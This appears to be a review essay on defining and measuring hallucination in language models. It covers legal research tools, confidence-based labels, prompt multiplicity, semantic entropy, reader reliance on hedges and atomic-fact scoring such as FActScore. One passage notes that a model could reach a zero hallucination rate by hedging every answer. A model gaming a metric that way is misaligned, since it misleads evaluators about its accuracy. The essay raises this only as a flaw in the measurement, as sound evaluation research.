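Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial research tools that retrieve documents from legal databases. They count a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that doesn't support the claim. They give the example of a question about whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. A response that says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, is accurate, but the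 same response citing *Miranda v. Arizona* is a hallucination. If the response cites nothing, they class it as incomplete, because it contains no false claim about a source.

Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three legal research products on 202 questions and graded the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on a third. These figures are out of date. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a study published in 2024 tested the technology of 2023, and the products have changed since.

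The companies had been using narrower definitions. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues consider this claim true only in that the links lead to real documents. They point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* after every answer would never hallucinate by that standard. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real case that another judge had decided.

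Access to a legal database probably accounts for part of the drop from 58–88% to 17–33%, because GPT-4 without a database hallucinated more often than the three products on the same 202 questions. That comparison is imperfect, though, since the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" and gave the products only the question.

Much of the remaining gap could come from differences in the questions. Dahl and colleagues asked about randomly selected cases, many of them obscure, and often requested an exact detail such as a citation or an opinion's author. Only 30 of the 202 questions in *Hallucination-Free?* tested such recall. Most of the others were research questions a lawyer might ask.

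Incomplete answers also lower the products' hallucination rates, because they still count in the total. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, either failing to answer or omitting citations. Close to half of its other answers contained a hallucination.

Magesh and colleagues count misgrounded answers as well as false ones, so the products' rates would probably be lower under the definition in *Large Legal Fictions*. This difference in definitions can't explain why the products scored better, and may even hide some of their advantage. Subtracting one study's rate from the other's therefore doesn't measure how much a legal database reduces hallucination.

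### The case for each rule

The main argument for strictness is that a reader can't tell a true addition from an invented one without looking elsewhere. Niu and colleagues add that models often get details wrong when they rely on memory, partly because it is out of date. They also say that developers usually instruct retrieval-based systems to stick to the documents. An unsupported statement is harder to catch with a bad citation than with none, because the citation gives the reader a reason to stop checking. Magesh and colleagues argue that misgrounded answers may be more dangerous than invented cases. A lawyer can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking it up, but has to read and understand a real one to see that it doesn't support the claim.

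Bao and colleagues argue that readers often value the background and reasoning that a model adds, which a strict rule against unsupported statements penalizes. Most of the summaries written by journalists in the study by Maynez and colleagues failed under such a rule.

A strict rule also penalizes models for gaps in the reference. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 claims that an automatic checker had marked as refuted by a collection of European heart guidelines. Only 284 actually contradicted the guidelines. The checker was wrong about another 235, which were consistent with them, and 50 were correct according to an outside source and did not directly contradict the guidelines. Counting those 50 as hallucinations would lower the model's score for giving correct information that the collection lacks.

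Leniency takes more work, however, because labeling an addition harmless requires someone to check outside the supplied document that it is true, and then judge whether a reader would welcome it. The strict rule is easier to justify when the model is instructed to use only the document, because even a true addition breaks that instruction. It is much harder to defend for open questions, where a supporting passage may be missing only because the search failed to find it.

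## Whether confidence is part of the definition

The archive dates the Orrin Street Bridge to 1932, so a model that writes "I think it opened in 1931, but I'm not sure" has the year wrong. It has also given the reader a warning. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only a confidently stated error is a hallucination, which is a narrower definition than most of the papers they audited use. Their argument has three premises:

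- Current models write fluently whether or not they are right. Almost every output is plausible on the surface, so a definition that requires plausibility excludes very little unless "plausible" means "confident".
- An expression of doubt gives the reader a reason to check. A confident error gives no such cue and is therefore more dangerous.
- Admitting doubt and asserting a falsehood are different behaviors. An error rate that mixes them doesn't show which of the two a new method has changed.

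The first premise is a good reason to drop plausibility from the definition, but not to replace it with confidence. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) count every factually incorrect output as a hallucination and record the model's certainty separately, which also distinguishes the two behaviors. The case for the narrower definition therefore depends mainly on how readers respond to errors with and without a warning.

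Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, arrive at a similar definition for a practical reason. Models can't reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones, so a model that refuses whenever it is unsure also withholds many correct answers. In a simulation with a realistic confidence signal, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. If a hedged error doesn't count as a hallucination, the model can instead give its best guess and state its doubt.

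### Three labels for a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues classify a question by how a model's answers change when they ask it in other ways. *c*₀ is the original prompt, and *V(Q)* is a set of other test conditions for the same question *Q*: paraphrases, different instructions, and different decoding settings, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Each response is correct, an expression of uncertainty, or a committed wrong answer. If the response to *c*₀ is correct, there is no hallucination. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels, taking *c*₀ and *V(Q)* together:

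- Semantic illusion: at least one response is correct.
- Expressed uncertainty: no response is correct, and at least one expresses uncertainty.
- Confabulation: every response is a committed wrong answer.

Semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations, and expressed uncertainty does not. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in a person's memory, often after brain damage. The idea is that a model with a semantic illusion has the knowledge but misapplies it, whereas a confabulating model probably lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it.

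The table puts one question to five invented models. The correct answer is 1932.

| Model | "When did the Orrin Street Bridge open?" | "The Orrin Street Bridge opened in which year?" | Original question, with permission to say "I don't know" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1931 | 1932 | 1931 | Semantic illusion |
| B | 1931 | 1930 | 1931 | Confabulation |
| C | 1931 | 1930 | I don't know | Expressed uncertainty |
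| D | I don't know | 1932 | I don't know | Semantic illusion |
| E | 1932 | 1931 | 1931 | No hallucination |

One difficulty is that the labels describe a model's behavior over the whole set of prompts, while the argument about danger concerns the one response a reader sees. Model C answered the original question with a plain "1931", which gives the reader no cue to check, but its error doesn't count as a hallucination because the model expresses doubt under another instruction. Model D is labeled as hallucinating even though it answered the original question with "I don't know".

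### The test of fourteen methods

Kim and colleagues tested the labels on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, both small models by the standards of late 2026, using short factual questions from the TriviaQA and SimpleQA benchmarks. They used 30 paraphrases of each question, up to four instructions and five decoding settings, for up to 600 combinations per question.

Labels based on about ten paraphrases nearly matched those based on all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. Decoding settings had little effect on the labels. For Llama, the labels agreed across settings 85% of the time, even though the answers were identically worded only 34% of the time.

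The instructions mattered much more. Three of them asked for a short answer, and the fourth added, "If uncertain, say: I don't know." With only the first three, 36% of the questions that the models did not answer correctly were classed as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When the researchers included the fourth, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The share of these questions that counted as hallucinations therefore fell from 98% to 68%, although the models and the original prompts had not changed.

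They then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each method only the original question. The table covers the seven that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. In each cell, the first number is based on labels from the three plain instructions and the second on labels from all four. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the method predicts that a hallucination is more likely.

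| Label | Mean hallucination score | Missed by the method | Corrected, of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 0.43 / 0.42 | 35.6% / 35.9% | 29.5% / 30.4% |
| Confabulation | 0.54 / 0.42 | 34.2% / 50.4% | 3.9% / 2.2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.61 / 0.57 | 22.9% / 30.8% | 0.0% / 0.4% |

The methods gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty and missed it least often. Kim and colleagues consider this a failure because they don't count expressed uncertainty as hallucination, and they warn that a method could look good merely by finding it. They attribute the result to the methods searching for signs of doubt, which are absent from the wording of a confabulation. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that judge doubt from the wording were the best at finding expressed uncertainty and the worst at finding confabulations. Methods that examine the model's internal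 states were the best at finding confabulations.

This result is weaker than it looks. The gap between 0.61 and 0.54 is small compared with the variation among the seven methods, whose scores had standard deviations of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Also, only 2% of the questions were labelled as expressed uncertainty under the plain instructions. Most of the questions that gained this label under the fourth instruction resemble model C's, where the model gave a committed wrong answer to the original prompt. A method that flagged one of those had found a confident error, which is what Kim and colleagues want a hallucination detector to do.

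The difference in correction is much more convincing. The methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and no more than 4% of the confabulations, with standard deviations below 9 percentage points. Among all 14 methods, only those that use outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%.

One objection is that this is true by definition, because a confabulation is an error that rephrasing has failed to fix. Kim and colleagues respond that the methods had no access to the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't rephrase anything. This answers most of the objection, but an answer that varies between attempts may still be easier to correct by almost any change, including one that adds no insight into why the model was wrong.

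The labels also depend on how many prompts an evaluator tries. More prompts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model can't reach. Lucky guesses can contribute to these label changes. A model that guesses a date correctly 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts, and 79% in thirty. In the experiment, Gemma answered the typical semantic illusion correctly on only 17% of paraphrases, and Llama on 13%. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses.

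### Answers that change with the prompt

Benchmark scores can hide this kind of variation. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks of factual questions. They changed details of the prompt that should not matter, such as the order of the options, and checked whether each model's choices changed. They call this variation in choices "prompt multiplicity".

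On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama 2 13B Chat had an average accuracy of 34.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points across prompts, but it changed its choice on 60.5% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but changed its choice on 31.0%. Accuracy can stay steady while choices change because a model may get 35 of 100 questions right with one prompt and a largely different 35 right with another.

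These percentages include changes from one wrong option to another. *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation*, a 2025 workshop abstract, makes the stronger claim that more than 50% of responses switch between correct and incorrect on some benchmarks, including Med-HALT.

Ganesh and colleagues argue that errors that change with the prompt and errors that persist cause different harms. One Med-HALT question describes a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options, which could confuse a doctor or destroy trust in the model. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline every time, although it has known risks in pregnancy. Asking again with the options reordered would have exposed the first model's unreliability but not the second's.

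To separate the two, they measure self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same choice. If self-consistency is at least 0.8, they classify the question as prompt-agnostic factuality when the answer is right and as a prompt-agnostic error when it is wrong. If it is below 0.8, they classify the question as "randomness", even if the model answered the standard prompt correctly.

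This differs from how Kim and colleagues label errors. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to nine of ten prompts, including the original, and the right answer to the tenth. Of the 45 pairs of prompts, 36 produce the same answer, so self-consistency is exactly 0.8 and the question is a prompt-agnostic error. Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion because of the one right answer, and would expect it to be comparatively easy to correct.

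Ganesh and colleagues also examined 12 combinations of four common detection scores and three benchmarks. The average score differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of them, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six. They conclude that detectors find inconsistency instead of error, though the results better support the weaker claim that detectors find mostly inconsistency. They acknowledge that averaging the scores may conceal some of the detectors' ability. The study concerns consistency and not expressed confidence, because the models could only pick an option and had no way to hedge.

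### Semantic entropy and the other meaning of "confabulation"

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that controls the randomness in the model's word choice. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes answers KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues call this a confabulation. If the G12D answer came first, Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion, because another attempt produces the right answer.

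Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude from confabulation cases in which a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception. Kim and colleagues call those cases confabulations, as long as the model never expresses doubt. The two papers nearly reverse each other's terms, although Yarin Gal is an author of both.

| Responses to the same question | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Ganesh and colleagues |
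|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, but sometimes right | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Randomness, unless one answer dominates |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation | Randomness |
| The same wrong answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Prompt-agnostic error |

The older sense is still in use, for example in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. A reader who sees that a method "detects confabulations" needs to check which sense applies, because a method that finds arbitrary answers may not help with persistent ones.

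Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. Farquhar and colleagues have the model answer a question ten times, then use a language model to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(*c*) ln P(*c*),

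where the sum covers the groups and P(*c*) is the probability of an answer in group *c*. In the simplest version, this is just the group's share of the ten answers.

Suppose a model gives 1931 as the opening year of the Orrin Street Bridge six times, 1932 three times and 1930 once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.90. If the model answers 1931 all ten times, the entropy is 0 and the method does not flag the answer, even though 1931 is wrong.

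Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for ordinary entropy, which treats differently worded answers as different even when they mean the same thing. The test included every kind of mistake, so it probably understates how well semantic entropy detects arbitrary ones.

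*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models grow, inconsistent errors become much less frequent, but errors that a model repeats across attempts stay as frequent or become more so. All four types of detector in the study had serious trouble identifying these repeated errors.

### Fluent, consistent and confident

A model can state a wrong answer fluently even when it is not confident by other measures. Kim and colleagues judge confidence by wording, and treat a response as confident unless it expresses doubt. Simhi and colleagues measure certainty inside the model, for instance by the probability it assigns to its answer. A model that narrowly prefers 1931 to 1932 may still write "1931" without expressing doubt, so its wording would count as confident despite its low internal certainty.

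Simhi and colleagues sort errors by the model's internal certainty and by whether it can produce the right answer when asked directly. They are most concerned about high-certainty errors on questions the model can answer correctly, because methods that work well on average do poorly on these. In one test of a Mistral model, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that the model's certainty exceeded the threshold for high certainty in about 20% of hallucinations.

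Judging confidence by wording is practical, but it makes the rate easy to manipulate. A model that begins every answer with "I may be wrong" could reach a hallucination rate of zero without correcting any errors. Yona and colleagues address this by requiring hedges to reflect the model's own uncertainty about each answer. A model should sound confident if it would probably repeat its answer when asked again, and doubtful if it would probably contradict it. This makes hedges informative, but evaluators have to measure how consistent the model's answers are as well as read the text.

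Kim and colleagues' definition of expressed uncertainty includes answers such as "I am not sure but maybe ..." In their experiment, however, they counted a response as uncertain only if the model refused to answer or gave a confidence score of zero. A guess of 1931 with 30% confidence would have counted as a committed answer. Their results therefore provide much evidence about refusals but very little about hedged falsehoods.

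### How readers respond to hedges

Studies of readers support the idea that plain statements sound confident. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual participants difficult geography questions and the opening words of an AI response, such as "I think it's...", and asked them to either rely on the response or look up the answer. Participants relied on responses with plain openings even more than on those with emphatic ones, and they relied less on hedged responses. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also notes that people perceive statements without markers of doubt as confident assertions.

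Confident errors can also change how people judge their own knowledge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants about small visual details in films and chose questions on which the AI model was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask for AI advice. In another, with no money at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. These experiments didn't compare plain advice with hedged advice, so they don't show how much hedging would help.

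A hedge doesn't make an error harmless. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 57% of an AI partner's unhedged wrong contributions and 41% of its hedged ones, but the difference was not statistically significant and the test included only 29 wrong contributions. Hedges seemed to have a larger effect on correct contributions, lowering acceptance from 87% to 49%. The effect also depends on the language. Rathi and colleagues found that the same bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged response in Japanese than in English, so an evaluator who excludes hedged errors could understate the risk to Japanese readers.

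Hedged and unhedged errors differ, and there is a good case for reporting them separately. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that common classifications give the same label to an error that a reader notices and discounts and to one that the reader acts on. But if people still accept many hedged errors, the evidence does not support excluding those errors from the count entirely.

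### The dispute over the word

Some researchers object to the term "hallucination". Müller and colleagues describe an argument by Hicks and colleagues that the term misrepresents the failure because a person who hallucinates misperceives the world, whereas a language model generates output without regard to whether it is true. Müller and colleagues also cite a review of 14 databases that found no consistent use of the term.

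The proposed replacements for "hallucination" have problems too. "Confabulation" still compares model errors to human illness, and it already has two nearly opposite technical meanings. Ganesh and colleagues use "randomness" instead, partly to avoid treating models as people and partly to avoid making claims about what a model knows. In a study that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of the researchers preferred "fabrication", but that word could suggest an intention to deceive.

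Farquhar and colleagues agree that metaphors for language models need care, but they keep "hallucination" because its wide adoption suggests that it points to something important. Kim and colleagues also keep it as the general term. Changing the word might discourage misleading comparisons with human perception, but evaluators would still have to decide whether to count a hedged statement such as "I think it opened in 1931."

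## What counts as an atomic fact

Many evaluations of long answers split the text into atomic facts, short claims meant to carry one piece of information each. But researchers have not agreed on how much information counts as one piece. An evaluator could split the bridge answer into four claims or five, depending on whether the county record and the year the bridge lost it count as one claim or two.

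### Summary content units

The idea of an atomic fact comes from research on summarization. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) wanted to score summaries by how much important content they included. People choose different content when they summarize the same documents, so Nenkova and Passonneau collected several human summaries of the same news and looked for information that recurred. They called each piece they identified a "summary content unit".

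One example uses four summaries of news about the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. All four mention, in different words, that two Libyans were accused of the bombing, so the accusation is a unit with a weight of 4. Three of the summaries date the indictment to 1991, which is a separate unit with a weight of 3. A summary's score is the total weight of its units, divided by the highest total possible for a summary with that many units.

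Nenkova and Passonneau defined a procedure for comparing summaries and limited each unit to at most one clause, but they deliberately did not define a unit by its meaning. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) later explains that units vary in size intentionally, from a modifier to a clause, depending on what the summaries share. In the Lockerbie example, one summary left out the date of the indictment, so the annotators had a reason to separate the date from the accusation.

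The procedure was fairly reliable. When the two researchers independently annotated four summaries about Philippine Airlines, their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where values above 0.67 count as good. But the units depend on which summaries an evaluator collects. Four summaries contained about 34 to 40 distinct units, and ten contained about 60. Nenkova and Passonneau accepted this because they did not believe a text has one correct breakdown of its content.

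### How FActScore works

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines an atomic fact in a language model's output as "a short sentence conveying one piece of information" and likens it to a summary content unit. Researchers set the boundaries of summary content units by comparing several summaries, but an evaluator checking a single answer has no other versions to compare it with.

FActScore uses a unit smaller than a sentence because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Marking all of those sentences wrong would treat a sentence with one small error the same as one that is entirely made up. A "partly supported" label would avoid this, but annotators may disagree about when to use it.

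The original evaluation had four steps:

1. The researchers sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked each model for a biography of each person.
2. They removed the responses in which the model declined to answer.
3. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into atomic facts, and human annotators revised the results.
4. Other annotators labeled each fact as supported by the English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request.

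For a response *y*, let *A*(*y*) be the list of its atomic facts and *C* the knowledge source. The score of the response is

*f*(*y*) = (1 / |*A*(*y*)|) Σ **1**[*C* supports *a*],

where the sum covers every fact *a* in *A*(*y*), and **1**[...] equals 1 if *C* supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The FActScore of a model *M* is the average over the prompts it answers:

FActScore(*M*) = E[*f*(*M*(*x*)) | *M* responds to *x*].

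A biography with 10 facts counts as much toward the model's score as one with 60. Refusals do not affect the score, and leaving information out does not lower it.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which had web search, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. All three systems are now out of date, but researchers still use the method and its biographies.

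The published label counts imply that irrelevant facts stayed in the total and counted against the model. Perplexity AI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Leaving out the irrelevant facts would raise its score to about 85% and ChatGPT's to about 65%, widening the gap between them from 13 points to about 21.

Human annotation cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version. InstructGPT splits the text into facts, a program retrieves Wikipedia passages, and a language model labels each fact true or false. For each of the three systems tested, the best variant came within 2 percentage points of the human score. But no single variant was best for all three, and the test compared only overall scores, in which facts wrongly labeled true offset facts wrongly labeled false. The researchers then used the automatic version to score biographies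 that 12 models each wrote of another 500 people.

*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the pipeline with models that anyone can download, using Olmo to split the text and Gemma to check the facts. GPT-4's biographies score 50.1% in this version, compared with 59.9% and 73.1% in two automatic versions from 2023. The two 2023 versions use the same splitter, so their scores differ because of the checking step.

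Model rankings vary much less. Lage and Ostermann compared ten models, and their results correlated above 0.99 with those of each older version. Their ranking matches one older version's exactly and differs from the other's only in the order of GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

### The three assumptions

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score:

- Whether the knowledge source supports a fact is undebatable.
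- Every atomic fact is equally important.
- Pieces of information in the knowledge source do not conflict or overlap.

FActScore uses biographies and Wikipedia because they satisfy its assumptions reasonably well, though not perfectly. When two annotators labeled the same facts, they agreed on 96% for InstructGPT but only 88% for Perplexity AI. The researchers examined 30 of Perplexity AI's unsupported facts and classed five as subjective, including praise for an actor that the system had copied from a quotation. In one other case, Wikipedia was inconsistent about whether Sajid Nadiadwala had won one award or several for directing the film *Kick*.

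The hardest assumption to defend is that all facts are equally important. Under it, a wrong release date for a minor film lowers a model's score as much as a wrong nationality. In *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), a dataset for testing automatic fact-checkers, annotators rated the importance of 678 claims from ChatGPT's answers. They placed 419 in the top category, 227 in the middle and 32 at the bottom. Summary content units had weights to reflect such differences.

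Weighting all facts equally also makes the score depend more on how the text is split. If the splitter cuts a passage about someone's education into ten facts but leaves a passage about their crimes as one, the education passage counts ten times as much.

### One sentence, several scores

Defining an atomic fact as "one piece of information" leaves it unclear how to divide a sentence. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was actually an English mathematician and philosopher. The table shows four ways to split the sentence.

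| Units | Supported | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician; philosopher; food critic; French | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| French mathematician; philosopher; food critic | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The first split is the most informative because it shows exactly which parts are wrong. But an evaluator could reasonably treat "French mathematician" as one description, and the definition does not rule this out.

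Smaller units raise the score in this example because they separate true information from false, but they can lower it in others. Suppose a model writes that the Orrin Street Bridge opened on 7 June 1931 and was designed by Ada Finch. The archive confirms the designer but gives the opening date as 4 May 1932. If the date is one unit, the archive supports one of two claims, or 50%. If the day, month and year are separate units, it supports one of four, or 25%.

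More recent definitions leave similar questions open. *FactCorrector* (2026) keeps the 2023 wording almost unchanged. *CREDENCE* (2026) allows each claim at most one "independently verifiable assertion". It also requires the claims to cover the sentence, keep every person or thing it names, and avoid near-repetition. The one-assertion limit would separate "French" from "mathematician", since a checker can verify each separately. But a checker can also verify the month of the bridge's opening without the day, so the limit seems to require splitting dates too, which few evaluators do.

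*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) requires an atomic fact to contain exactly one entity and one piece of information about it. "Ada Finch designed the Orrin Street Bridge" names two entities, so to count it as one atomic fact, the splitter has to treat one entity as information about the other. The definition also still depends on what counts as "one piece of information."

### The same biographies, split in different ways

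Wanner and colleagues tested how much the splitting method matters in practice. They took the 6,000 biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 models, split them in several ways, and kept the checking method the same. They judged each split by three qualities:

- Coverage: the units include everything the sentence claims. A split of the Babbage sentence that lists only "mathematician" has low coverage.
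- Coherence: the sentence really claims each unit. A split that adds "Babbage was a dancer" has low coherence.
- Atomicity: the units are as small as possible. "Philosopher and food critic" has low atomicity.

Wanner and colleagues introduced DecompScore to measure decomposition quality automatically. A checker like FActScore's judges whether the original sentence, rather than Wikipedia, supports each unit. DecompScore is the average number of supported units per biography. Because it is an average count rather than a percentage, a method scores higher by producing more supported units. Wanner and colleagues prefer the method with the highest score, especially if a reading of its output also shows good coverage and atomicity.

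They compared six main methods. Four give a language model an instruction and worked examples: the original FActScore prompt, a prompt by Chen and colleagues, a prompt from the WiCE dataset of Wikipedia claims, and their own. A fifth adds a grammatical analysis of the sentence to the prompt. The last uses PredPatt, a program that extracts phrases using grammatical rules, and a language model then rewrites the phrases as sentences. The table gives averages across the 12 models.

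| Splitting method | Units per biography | Supported by the sentence (DecompScore) | Share supported by the sentence | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt | 32.9 | 32.1 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
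| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 98.1% | 33.0% |

Five of the six methods give FActScores between 33.0% and 35.3%. The sixth, PredPatt, gives 24.1% and often produces claims that are not in the original sentence. For example, it derived "Rights are civil" from a mention of "civil rights". The methods with the most and the fewest units both give 33.0%, so the number of units does not by itself determine the score.

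Differences for individual models are larger. GPT-4 scores 51.1% with Wanner and colleagues' prompt and 56.1% with Chen and colleagues' prompt. The ranking can also change. Alpaca 65B is 3.3 points ahead of InstructGPT with the FActScore prompt but 0.4 points behind it with the WiCE prompt. GPT-4 ranks first with every method except PredPatt, where it ranks third.

The biographies also included refusals, such as apologies for having no information about a person, and the splitters divided these into claims. This probably explains why ChatGPT scored 52.2% with the FActScore prompt, while Min and colleagues reported 60.4% for the same biographies. The two studies' scores are nearly identical for models that never refused. Wanner and colleagues recommend removing any unit that the original sentence doesn't support, which raises ChatGPT's score to 59.9%.

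The worked examples in a prompt seem to matter more than the instruction. Chen and colleagues tell the model to split "as much as possible", but their prompt uses the same examples as the FActScore prompt and produces almost the same number of units. Instructions may matter more in other settings. *CREDENCE* uses the same prompt for every model because model-specific prompts had created gaps of up to 0.14 on Semantic-F1, which has a maximum of 1.

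### A rule from philosophy

Wanner and colleagues based their own examples on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's definition of an atomic fact as a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. They combined this with neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of meaning that treats events as individuals too. Under the resulting rule, each unit gives one property of one individual or one relation between two individuals.

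They apply it to the sentence "Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea in 1967". The birth is an event with its own place and date, so the sentence yields five units:

- Song Kang-ho was born.
- His birth occurred in Gongju.
- His birth occurred in South Korea.
- His birth occurred in 1967.
- Gongju is in South Korea.

This is much more precise than "one piece of information", but the units still overlap, since the second and fifth together imply the third. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had a similar theory, wanted elementary propositions to be independent of one another. He later gave up the theory, partly because simple statements about color aren't independent. If a spot is entirely red, it can't also be entirely green. Wanner and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring only that each unit be a claim made in the sentence.

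Language models only partly follow the rule. Wanner and colleagues split a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy into 15 units by hand. A model given examples of their method produced eight, and the FActScore prompt produced six. Only the manual split separates the day, month and year of Hitchcock's death.

### Why more units need not be better

DecompScore rises when a splitter divides a sentence more finely, but also when it repeats information. For example, GPT-4 wrote in one sentence that the mathematician John Nash showed an early aptitude for mathematics and earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University, in 1948. The table uses the splits that Wanner and colleagues published, on the assumption that the year is the sentence's only error.

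| Split | Units | Units that give the year | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 12 | 2 | 83% |
| FActScore prompt | 9 | 1 | 89% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 9 | 3 | 67% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| WiCE prompt | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The FActScore prompt and Wanner and colleagues' prompt both produce nine units. Wanner and colleagues' units include the year three times, once for both degrees together and once for each degree. The FActScore units repeat the claim about the degrees, adding first the university, then its current name, then the year. If Nash had never earned a bachelor's degree, five of the nine FActScore units would be false. Wanner and colleagues criticize this repetition because it makes an error harder to locate.

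Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that a model could get a very high DecompScore by repeatedly paraphrasing the same facts, and proposes three measures instead. Completeness is the probability that the units together cover the original text, and correctness is the share of units that the text supports. The third measure is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues apply to repeated answers. Huang applies it to the units of a single decomposition, so a list of distinct claims scores higher than a list of paraphrases.

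An evaluator needs all three measures, because a splitter can produce varied claims by inventing them. In Huang's test, the small model Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest semantic entropy, 2.62, compared with 0.32 for the larger Qwen3-32B. But the original text supported only 11% of Llama-3.2-3B's claims, versus 95% of Qwen3-32B's.

Another remedy is to count repeated information once. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a claim as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches details such as dates as separate qualifiers. The core statement counts as one unit, and so does each qualifier. One example is a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo winning two trophies, the Campeonato Paulista and the Copa do Brasil, while playing for Corinthians. The method may split this sentence into two claims, one for each trophy, and attach Corinthians to both. That makes four units for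 three pieces of information, so the method removes the duplicate before calculating the score.

They compared this score with two others, one based on simple three-part claims and one on sentences that keep their details. On 157 ChatGPT biographies from the original FActScore study, all three scores differed from the human score by an average of 8 to 10 percentage points with each of the five language models used. Their score had the smallest difference each time, usually by a small margin. However, the human scores are based on FActScore's atomic facts, so the test partly measures how closely each method reproduces those units and can't establish that they were the right units to use.

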